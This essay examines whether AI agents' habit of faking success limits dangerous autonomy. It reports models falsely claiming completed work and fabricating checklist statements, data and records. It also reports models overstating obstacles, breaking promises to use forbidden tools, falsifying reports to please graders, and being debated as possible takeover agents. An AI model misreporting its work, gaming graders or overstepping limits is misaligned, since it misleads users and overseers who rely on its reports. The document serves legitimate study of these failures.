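# Does the habit of faking success on hard-to-check tasks limit dangerous AI autonomy?

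## The argument and where it comes from

AI agents often report a job as finished when it isn't, especially when nobody can easily check the work. Some people argue that this fault, which irritates paying customers, also limits how much harm an AI can do on its own. They reason that an AI that fakes its way through a difficult project for its user would also fake steps in a dangerous scheme, such as buying equipment or building infrastructure, and the scheme would fail because many of those steps never happened. If they are wrong, relying on the fault for protection would be a serious mistake.

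### Agents, graders and checking

Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* distinguishes "agentic" AI tools from familiar chatbots, where the user asks one question and gets one answer. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps and with little or no human input. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes leaving agents to do research during a hike. Clark came back to reports on the arrival of machine intelligence, solar panel prices and the fight over putting seatbelts in cars, each of which would have taken Clark perhaps a week to produce. Clark was impressed, maybe rightly, but somebody would have to go back to the papers behind the reports to be sure of them, and that would take a good part of the time the agents had saved.

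Developers make models good at this sort of thing largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, usually many times, and a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt. Training then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how well the grader can tell good work from bad.

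A task is verifiable if checking the result is quick and reliable. For example, a program can test a list-sorting function on a thousand lists. On a hard-to-check task, checking is slow, laborious, disputed or barely easier than doing the work. Examples include judging whether a literature review was thorough or whether an experiment tested what it was meant to test. Most real projects mix the two kinds of work, and it can be hard to tell from outside which parts are which.

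### What Greenblatt reported

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He disagreed with the many people, especially AI company employees, who think current models are well aligned, meaning that the models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. He based his view mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

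Greenblatt complains that the models stop early, oversell what they have done and play down the problems. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left something out and then claimed to have finished. Its final report typically listed at length everything it had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks, and included little or nothing about what was missing. The missing parts tended to be the tricky ones, where failure was most likely and nobody could see at a glance whether the work was complete. Yet when Greenblatt asked the model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it usually answered at once that it had not.

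One episode shows most of this. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a body of code to "async", a style of programming in which a program can work on one job while it waits for another. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan, which included testing. It then added async versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests all passed because they were still running the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When asked whether it had actually done the conversion, the model said it hadn't. Greenblatt then explicitly told it to remove the old versions. It removed some of them and again didn't mention the rest.

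Software is supposed to be easy to check, and this job came with ready-made tests, yet the model passed them without doing the job. The problem doesn't seem to be unique to Greenblatt. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay described the same thing with Opus 4.6. The model writes a new function beside the old one, moves some of the code over, and reports that the job is complete while most of the program still uses the old function. The commenter had never seen the model finish when the code called a function in more than about a hundred places.

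Greenblatt uses the term apparent-success-seeking for the model's general tendency to make its work look successful at the expense of making it succeed. He tried hard to get rid of it. He told the model to be thorough and to resist its bias towards stopping early, but it often stopped early anyway. He gave it a checklist to complete before finishing, then made it call in a second AI as a reviewer. When the reviewer found something missing, the model would cite time constraints that didn't exist. He added software that blocked the model from exiting until it printed a statement that it had completed the checklist, but it sometimes printed this when it wasn't true. A confident write-up could also persuade reviewers that the work was fine, occasionally even when he had told them exactly which kind of cheating to look for.

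These measures eventually helped. Greenblatt estimates that where the trouble was worst, he resolved one aspect of it by about 80% and a related one by about 50%, with some slowdown and bloat. He also says he could not have done it without human judgement. An AI running a scheme of its own would have no human to patch the loopholes, so this bears on whether the habit limits dangerous autonomy.

Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than its predecessor, but Greenblatt saw it cheat more, on some kinds of task well over half the time. He doesn't think the comparison is clean, though, as he had also moved on to tasks that invite cheating. For instance, when building a cyberattack program, it makes sense to simulate some parts of the attack while working on others. He found that models would sometimes present mostly simulated results as a full success.

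All of this is the experience of one heavy user. Greenblatt often works on very hard tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and he often runs agents for long stretches without human involvement, close to the limit of what they can manage. He expects people who work closely with a model on routine programming to see much less of the problem. An AI company employee who responded at length agreed that this way of working brings out the behaviour more than most uses do, but also came to think the behaviour was more common than they had assumed. Long, difficult, unsupervised projects are therefore a poor guide to everyday coding, but they are about as close as ordinary work gets to a long and dangerous scheme.

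Greenblatt guesses that training left Anthropic's models with a jumble of habits and something like motivated reasoning, and that the main cause of the behaviour is how graders score hard-to-check tasks during RL. He does not interpret it as deliberate sabotage or as the work of a model with coherent goals of its own, and he had not seen the models tell a direct lie in an obviously intentional way. He also admits that in many of his examples he can't tell how much is misdirected effort and how much is lack of ability. The dispute that followed was largely about that uncertainty.

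### The exchange in the comments

Greenblatt's essay lists AI takeover among the possible results of stronger versions of the habit. In that scenario, far more capable AIs seize control because that is the most reliable way to keep appearing to succeed. One reader found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. The reader argued that any takeover would have to be a large conspiracy of AI agents, and that no conspiracy in history had succeeded with members this careless. Since hardly anything in the physical world is as easy to check as software, the reader doubted that a conspiracy of "lazy minions", who imitate work whenever they can, could succeed.

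Greenblatt answered that his scenario requires AIs far more capable than today's, and that an AI driven mainly by looking good can still try extremely hard. Current models already try hard on difficult tasks if the results are fairly easy to check. The reader thought the whole argument depended on the phrase "sufficiently capable". AI abilities are strong where results are easy to verify and weak elsewhere, and the reader saw no reason to assume that this would change.

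The reader offered Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, as a human parallel. Holmes was very good at appearing successful and kept up a complicated deception for years, but it eventually failed because the product never worked. The reader called the analogy imperfect, since Holmes's case is about deception and the argument is about dysfunction inside the conspiracy. Another problem is that an enterprise that runs on apparent success may do a lot of damage even if it is bound to fail. Theranos raised a great deal of money and gave patients unreliable test results before it collapsed.

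Greenblatt expects sloppiness to spoil the safety research that people will want future AIs to do, because that research is so hard to check. The reader then asked why the same sloppiness wouldn't spoil any sufficiently complex takeover plan.

Greenblatt replied that the answer depends on why the AI is sloppy. If it can't do any better, it will be sloppy in its own schemes too. If it could do a good job but is putting its effort into something else, its poor work for a user is weak evidence of how it would perform when pursuing its own aims. He thought today's models were somewhere in between. His takeover scenario involved AIs able to run, without human help, all the manufacturing and research behind a robot army much stronger than the conventional militaries of early 2026. Any sloppiness in such AIs would not protect the people they attacked. It might still be very hard to get good conceptual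 safety research out of them, because people can check whether a robot army appears to work but have no comparable test for a theory of AI alignment.

The reader accepted that AIs might one day outdo humans at hard-to-check work, but expected them to have stopped faking success by then. Until they stopped, the reader thought, AIs were unlikely to manage even basic military procurement (buying equipment and supplies) on their own, especially with other AIs trying to swindle them, and they were even further from being able to equip a robot army.

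Greenblatt and the reader agree that an AI with the fault in full would make a poor conspirator, and that a much better AI might not have it. They disagree about whether AIs would overcome the fault in all kinds of work at once. The reader treats it as a general weakness that AIs either have or have overcome. On Greenblatt's account, AIs could overcome it in running factories and supply chains, where results eventually show, but still have it in conceptual research, where results may never show. That would be the worst combination, because AIs would be good enough to take over but not good enough, or not willing enough, to help prevent a takeover.

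Greenblatt's robot army example doesn't quite settle the matter in his favour, because a product that can be checked can still depend on many steps that nobody checked. Testers can confirm on a range that a robot walks and shoots. They would find it harder to establish whether the army has enough spare parts for a six-month campaign, or whether a supplier quietly swapped in a cheaper component, and real armies have long got such things wrong.

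Another commenter attacked the reader's picture of the lazy minion with the counterexample of slave rebellions. A slaveholder sees workers who do as little as possible and can only be trusted with tasks that somebody checks. He would be wrong to conclude that they could never organise a revolt, because they behave that way when working for him and less so when working for themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who infers lack of ability from lack of effort, but it may not carry over well to AI. Enslaved people had skills and purposes of their own before anyone forced them to work, whereas an agent got its working habits from training and may be no more diligent when working for itself.

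### The four premises

Nobody in the thread laid the argument out in full. It seems to need four premises:

1. Agents fake hard-to-check work.
2. Dangerous schemes depend on such work, heavily enough that faking it would sink them.
3. The habit persists whatever aim the scheme serves, including an aim of the AI's own.
4. Training will not remove the habit before agents become capable of such schemes in other respects.

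Together these give the limit argument: apparent-success-seeking also stops AIs from carrying out long, complex dangerous schemes. It needs all four.

The premise that agents fake hard-to-check work has the most direct support, and Greenblatt's account is only part of that support. But the argument also depends on how often agents fake it. A scheme with some room for error can survive one failed step in fifty. If one step in two fails, the scheme will probably fail too, unless some part of it catches the failures and redoes the work.

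It is much less clear whether dangerous schemes depend on hard-to-check work. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay observed that a lot of the work people call hard to check becomes easier to check with time. Nobody can say today whether a strategy memo is any good, but in six months its predictions will have come true or not. (The same commenter thought that some questions, such as whether a research agenda in AI alignment is sound, might not resolve even in two years.) Much of procurement can also be checked later, since the goods eventually arrive or they don't. Another commenter pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes and try to look more competent than they are, because it gets them hired and promoted, which is much the same reason the models do it. Large organisations still get factories built, which shows that a scheme can survive a certain amount of faking.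 It doesn't show that AI agents could do the same, because these organisations rely on auditors and inspections and still waste a good deal.

The slave rebellion and Greenblatt's question about causes both bear on the claim that the habit persists whatever aim the scheme serves. If the habit is a reflex that RL has trained into the model, it should appear in every long task, no matter whose idea the task was. If it is closer to shirking, it might vanish once the AI has a stake in the outcome. Greenblatt describes a jumble of habits with no single goal behind them, which sounds more like a reflex and to that extent supports the reader's side. However, he was describing the models of early 2026, and his takeover scenario is about very different ones.

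The premise about training depends on timing. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to fix a fault that their customers complain about, and Greenblatt himself thought it likely that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year. The limit argument could still hold after such an improvement if the remaining faking were concentrated in the work that a dangerous scheme needs, but it would fail if training fixed the habit in procurement and left it only in philosophy.

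Even if every premise holds, the argument applies only to AIs acting alone. A person who uses agents to do harm can check the agents' work and have them redo it, as Greenblatt did with his.

### A delay or a ceiling

People who find the limit argument persuasive may mean different things by it, and evidence for a weak version may not support a strong one.

The weakest version of the argument is that the habit delays dangerous autonomy. Agents can't yet carry out dangerous schemes on their own, partly because they fake too much of the work. How useful the delay is depends on how fast AI is otherwise advancing. A common measure of that progress is the time horizon, which the AI evaluation group METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, who co-wrote METR's paper, explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that it measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can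 work unattended. Kwa put the growth at about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out. At that pace, a delay of a year or two would be useful, but not enough to base a safety plan on.

In a stronger version of the argument, the habit limits what AIs can do for as long as developers train them in roughly the present way. More computing power and more RL would then keep making agents better at verifiable tasks without making them reliable at the rest. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis defends the related view that unbounded progress is possible only on easily verifiable tasks, while the broader gains from more data and computing power come at a pace tied to humans. This view is about ability in general rather than faking in particular. It also allows for considerable danger, because Ruthenis finds it plausible that present methods will produce somewhat general researchers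 and engineers. A limit on ability is reassuring only if it is lower than what a dangerous scheme requires, and a scheme that consists mainly of buying and building things might need no more than competent engineers.

A reader in Greenblatt's comments suggested that advances in RL might remove the habit of faking success. If so, the habit would only delay dangerous autonomy. Alternatively, the reader suggested, removing it might take something that works like shame, a kind of internal enforcement that may not be compatible with RL as developers now practise it. In that case, the habit would limit dangerous autonomy until somebody invented a different way to train models.

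The strongest version of the argument is that the ceiling is permanent, because no training method and no way of organising agents to check one another will ever get honest work out of AIs on hard-to-check tasks. It is very hard to see what could establish this. Humans also learn largely from rewards that other people give on imperfect information, and many cut corners when nobody is looking, yet they have managed to equip armies. Anyone who defends a permanent ceiling has to explain what stops AIs from ever doing the same, and nobody in the exchange with Greenblatt tried.

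## How training can reward looking finished

How long agents will keep faking hard-to-check work, and in which kinds of work, depends on what causes the habit. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt attributes it mainly to how work is graded in training. A single episode of RL is enough to illustrate the mechanism.

### One training episode

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks a language model to reproduce a published experiment, run three robustness checks on the result and write a report. A second model will grade the report against a list of requirements.

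The model reproduces the main result and runs two of the checks, but the third keeps crashing. It can spend another hour on the crash, say that the third check didn't finish, or write that all three checks support the finding.

The grader's list includes whether the model ran three checks. To confirm this, the grader would have to rerun everything, which would take about as long as the original work. So it reads the report, glances at the code and ticks the item. Finished work scores 10, and so does the false report, because the two look the same to this grader. A report that admits the crash scores 7.

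Common RL methods then update the model by comparing several attempts at the same task, making the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. With one finished attempt, one false report and one honest admission, the average score is 9. Training reinforces the finished attempt and the false report equally and discourages the honest admission. If the developer also penalises long attempts, the false report scores higher than the finished work because it took less time.

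### An illustrative model

A toy model shows what determines how strongly training rewards looking finished. Its numbers are made up, and nobody has fitted them to a real training run.

Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and c the amount that making the attempt lowers the expected score. In real training, c might come from a penalty for length or from the risk of running out of room and failing outright. Greenblatt suggests both as reasons why training may have rewarded stopping early. Finished work scores 1. A false report scores 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d, and 1 otherwise, so faking scores 1 − d on average.

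Suppose for now that admitting failure scores nothing. A model that tries, and fakes only if the attempt fails, averages s + (1 − s)(1 − d) − c. A model that fakes at once averages 1 − d. The difference is sd − c, so trying first is better only if sd exceeds c. Trying raises the score only when the attempt succeeds and the grader would have caught a fake.

If c = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a model with a 30% chance of success does better to try, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is more than c. With a 10% chance, the product is 0.05, which is less than c, so the model does better to fake at once. The break-even chance is 20%.

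The incentive to fake is stronger on work that is very hard to check. If the grader catches only one fake in twenty, s × d can't reach 0.1 even when success is certain, so faking is the better strategy even on work the model could easily have done. A user who sees only the fakes can't tell whether the model was unable to do the work or had no incentive to try. Greenblatt finds that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can help check, though he expects this to have partly separate causes.

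The same calculation applies to the parts of a task. A tricky part has a low s, and a part has a low d if nobody can see at a glance whether it was done. Opus 4.5 tended to skip such parts. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that RL rewarded the model for skipping parts where it might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that it had skipped them.

Now suppose the grader gives a reward, a, for an honest admission. After a failed attempt, admitting failure earns more than faking success only if a exceeds 1 − d. With d = 0.5, a reward of 0.6 is enough. But the model can also get this reward without trying. If it tries, and admits failure when it fails, it can expect s + (1 − s)a − c. If it admits at once that it hasn't done the task, it gets a. Trying is therefore better only if s(1 − a) exceeds c.

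| Policy (c = 0.1, d = 0.5) | Expected score at s = 0.3 | Expected score at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Try, then fake if it fails | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Try, then admit if it fails (a = 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Admit at once (a = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Try, then admit if it fails (a = 0.8) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Admit at once (a = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a reward of 0.6, the model with a 30% chance tries and admits it if it fails, which is what the developer wants. The model with a 10% chance stops faking, but it also doesn't try. With a reward of 0.8, both give up without trying. In practice, such a model might declare hard problems impossible. Greenblatt already sees some of this. When a result is difficult but probably achievable, models often assert that some fundamental obstacle rules it out.

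To get both effort and honesty, the developer has to set a between 1 − d and 1 − c/s. That range is empty unless s × d exceeds c, which is the condition for trying in the first place. So a reward for admission can't get a model to attempt a task that it would otherwise have faked at once. It can only turn the fake into an honest refusal. To get more attempts, the developer has to make trying cheaper, catch more fakes or punish them harder. (Scoring a caught fake at −1 instead of 0 has the same effect here as doubling d.)

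Real graders also fail some finished work by mistake. If they do this with probability f, and admitting failure still scores zero, trying beats faking without trying only if s(d − f) exceeds c. With f = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, s(d − f) for the model with a 30% chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than c, so the model goes back to faking. A stricter grader therefore helps only if it also gets better at telling finished work from faked work.

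A model doesn't need to do any of this arithmetic. RL will favour the better-paying policy anyway, provided the model sometimes stumbles on it.

### Workers and bonuses

Economists have studied a version of this problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measurable part makes the worker put more effort into it, but if the worker's attention is limited, the other parts get less. The employer may then do best with a weak bonus or none, even if the measurable part alone would justify a strong one. In the standard example, teachers paid by test scores have reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity.

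During training, the grader can measure the report but not most of the work behind it, so the model learns to put its effort into the report. An employer with this problem can pay a flat salary and rely on the worker's willingness to do a decent job anyway. RL has no equivalent, because a model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. The closest a developer can come is to leave badly measured tasks out of RL and hope that good habits carry over from the rest of training.

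### A blind grader or missing cases

The explanation so far is that, at some point in training, the grader scored false reports as highly as finished work. We can call this the blind-grader explanation. In another explanation, the grader makes no mistakes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin, and nothing corrected the error.

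A model could learn to announce success in much the same way. Suppose its training consists of solvable problems with reliable tests. Every high-scoring attempt ends with a true claim that the work is done. Failed attempts score zero whatever the model reports (in the toy model, d is 1 and a is 0), so training favours neither faking success nor admitting failure. The model has only ever been rewarded when it claimed success, so it may well make the same claim when the work fails. The missing-cases explanation is that training never included cases in which the score depended on whether the model's claim matched its work.

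The two explanations call for different fixes. If graders fail to catch faked work, developers need better checking. If training leaves out certain cases, developers need to add new tasks, because better checking of the old ones wouldn't help. Weak grading should make faking worst where work is hardest to check, as it was in Greenblatt's experience, while missing cases should make it worst where the job differs from anything in training, for instance because a tool is broken. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents misreported file reviews they could have completed, which missing cases explain less well. Greenblatt isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives on their present training tasks.

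### Evaluators who see too little

There is good evidence that training can produce the habit of faking success when graders can't see all of an agent's work, though the clearest evidence predates today's agents. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare samples of a model's behaviour and the model trains on a score learned from their choices. In its analysis, the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did and forms a belief about the rest, so training favours whatever looks best given those beliefs.

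Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which a behaviour's apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. A model shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a model that does the best real work, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better overall. It shows overjustification if, by the same comparison, the evaluator underestimates it less but its real work is worse, for example because it spends too much effort proving that it has been working. They prove that when the best-looking behaviour isn't the best behaviour, a model that RLHF has fully optimised must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, with no random noise.

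One of their examples is an agent that has to install two pieces of software for a user who sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that if the second installation fails, the log doesn't show the failure. The user then has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the user thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, suppressing errors is the agent's best policy. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the user has to be before that stops being true, and their simulated agents switched to an ordinary installation at the calculated threshold. The user's suspicion has much the same effect as d in the toy model.

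They also gave the learning algorithm a correct description of what the evaluator could see and would believe. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback based on logs could not reveal how much the user minds the suppression.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. A model of human judgements scored the answers during training, while the score for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot group of evaluators had checked code in roughly that way. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

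After training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators approved 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards. With one version of the question-answering training, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65%. Evaluators don't seem to have been careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and keep their arguments consistent. Their programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed.

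The toy model treats d as fixed, but that version of the question-answering training lowered it from 0.59 to 0.35. With an effort cost of 0.1, a model would then need a 29% chance of success for trying to be worthwhile, up from 17%. Training against a weak grader can therefore make the grader weaker and reduce the reward for honest effort even further.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model on true correctness. That model misled people far less often when it was wrong, and its correctness improved. The training method was the same but the grader was different, which is strong evidence that the grader caused the difference in results. The effect may be much larger or smaller today, since these were small models from 2023 that gave single answers and didn't work with tools for hours.

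### What OpenAI said about o3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, would sometimes make false claims about what it had done, say it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or invent past experiences. OpenAI explains that models may learn during RL to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders, because they get a high reward when this works. It adds that models may pick up some deception earlier, from deceptive text in their training data. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), states more directly that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task to get a high reward.

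OpenAI, which trained o3, offers the blind-grader explanation as something that can happen, with o3 as an example, but doesn't identify a grader that rewarded o3 for false claims. Some of its evidence fits the missing-cases explanation at least as well. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time. Other problems arose in coding tasks without network access and when browsing tools returned errors. A training set of solvable problems would contain few such situations, though OpenAI doesn't say whether o3's training lacked them. For GPT-5, OpenAI both added impossible tasks and rewarded honest admission, so we can't tell from any improvement which explanation was right.

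Halstead and Westover document related behaviour in the smaller o3-mini. In one example, they asked it for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that difficult requests like this often lead the model to deceive intentionally, as its private reasoning shows. Greenblatt had not seen clearly intentional lies from Anthropic's models, so the habit may differ between companies' models.

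### Measuring what the model is after

A model may claim success out of habit or because it expects a grader to approve, and its words may be the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research changed what models believed about graders and checked whether their behaviour changed. They call this sensitivity to beliefs about graders reward-seeking.

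To change the model's beliefs, the researchers generated thousands of memos, articles and manuals from a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's graders prefer a compact way of building lists in Python and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't just imitate what they read. If the two copies then write different code, the researchers can tell whose preference the model follows.

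Højmark and colleagues did this with four snapshots from an o3 training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots were more inclined than the early ones to follow the grader over a rival, whether that rival was OpenAI's leadership, the users or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. This suggests that RL had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything it read.

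In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that graders reward completion, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that graders reward honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the documents taught about graders also affected the late snapshot much more than the early one in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

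A fixed habit of claiming success shouldn't respond to documents about graders, so the late snapshot had learned something more flexible than the simplest missing-cases story allows. But it could have learned this without a blind grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Even perfect grading on the training tasks therefore wouldn't separate them. The missing cases here are those in which pleasing the grader differs from doing what the developers want.

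Flawed grading seems to make reward-seeking worse. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. When choosing between compact lists and loops, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. Both explanations are probably partly right, and fixing the graders alone would probably leave some of the problem in place.

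The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, while the argument that faking success limits dangerous autonomy is about long projects. Similar signs have appeared elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. On its alignment blog, OpenAI quotes a model reasoning that "we only care about grade for this conversation."

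The promise test weakens the hope that this tendency will make AIs useless at long schemes. The late snapshot broke its promise in order to finish the job, in a setting where tests could show whether the code worked. A model that seeks a grader's approval will fake work if faking is enough to get it. If only real work will pass, the model has a reason to do the work, even by means it has promised not to use.

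## How often agents report work they did not do

If training rewards agents for appearing to have finished, many of their reports should fail to match the records of their work. Agent software normally saves a transcript of every command the agent ran and file it opened, so researchers can check a report without guessing the agent's intent. In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues used such transcripts to build OverclaimBench, probably the most thorough test of this so far. They count a response as overclaiming if it reports an action or a degree of completion that the transcript contradicts. A response can therefore overclaim even when the work is good, and an honest report of very little work doesn't count.

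### Five folders of files

OverclaimBench has five jobs, and in each the agent gets a folder of files and must write a one-page brief. The jobs are auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing the set-up of a company's cloud infrastructure (100), deciding whether a payments program is ready for release (221), vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and planning a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog (519).

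Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the folders, such as code that stored customers' full card numbers and a nightly backup that had been failing for weeks while reporting success. They didn't break any tools or withhold any files. In their prompts, they asked the agents to state what their review had covered and didn't pressure them to lie.

They tested twelve models. Eight came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and each ran in its own company's command-line program. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's program. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

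To measure reading, the researchers found the lines in each file that appeared nowhere else in the folder. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This standard is generous, since seeing one line of a long file is enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the report from each incomplete review with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed that the review was complete. The researchers repeated this judgement eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the incomplete runs.

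Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
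|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
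| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments program's 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

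Other reports misled without stating anything false. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not looked inside 85 of them. In more than half of its runs, Grok 4.6 did not disclose that it hadn't read everything. It seldom claimed outright that it had, so it would rank as the most honest of the twelve if only false statements were counted.

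Agents could also be candid about what they had not done. In another run, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Reviews that covered less than a tenth of the text claimed to be complete about as often as reviews that covered nearly all of it. This suggests that the agents were not just describing nearly complete reviews as complete.

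### What the false reports hid

Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Most of the difference comes from how much the agents read. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen every line needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not.

Reviews that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the defects, the worst result of any group, partly because a large share of them came from the proof job, where the defects were hardest to find. But readers knew from the admissions that someone still had to check the rest.

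Opening every file is also weak evidence of a thorough review. Of the reviews that did so, 18% had read less than half of the text, which helps explain why this group still missed about a third of the defects.

Over all 1,140 runs, about 55% ended in a misleading report. That rate applies to these jobs and can't be generalised to all the work agents do. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler folders did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have skewed the comparison between companies. There were only five jobs, and an agent's coverage depended heavily on which one it was doing. Agents that leave a review incomplete have also usually done part of it. In a follow-up experiment, agents working alone touched 87% of the files on average and reported half of the defects.

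A sensible reviewer might not open all 519 documents in a backlog, and Smyth and colleagues accept that searching for the important ones may be better. This excuses leaving files unread, but the agent was still wrong to tell the user that it had read them.

### Other ways of counting

OverclaimBench uses jobs that the agents could have finished. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues instead broke tools or removed files so that the agent could not do what the user asked. In the cases they examined closely, the agent often detected that it lacked the information but gave a confident answer anyway. One agent couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, so it picked a number. In the worst cases, the agent made up an entire medical record or policy report and saved it under the name of the file it was supposed to fetch. It then read the file back and analysed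 it as if it were real.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured a milder version of this behavior. After a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Fabrication depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response declared the failure. Agents reported the failure honestly when they were told about it, and fabricated mostly when they had to detect it themselves.

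Benchmarks that record the final state of a system allow another check. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service work for cases where the agent claimed success but the system's state showed failure. Where only the agent could act on the system, it claimed success in 45 to 48% of failures. In a telecoms setting where the simulated customer could also act, the figure was 3%. This may be because a customer who has to operate the phone can see that it still doesn't work, but Advani's figures don't establish this. In a second benchmark, the false-success rate was 75.8% among coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work.

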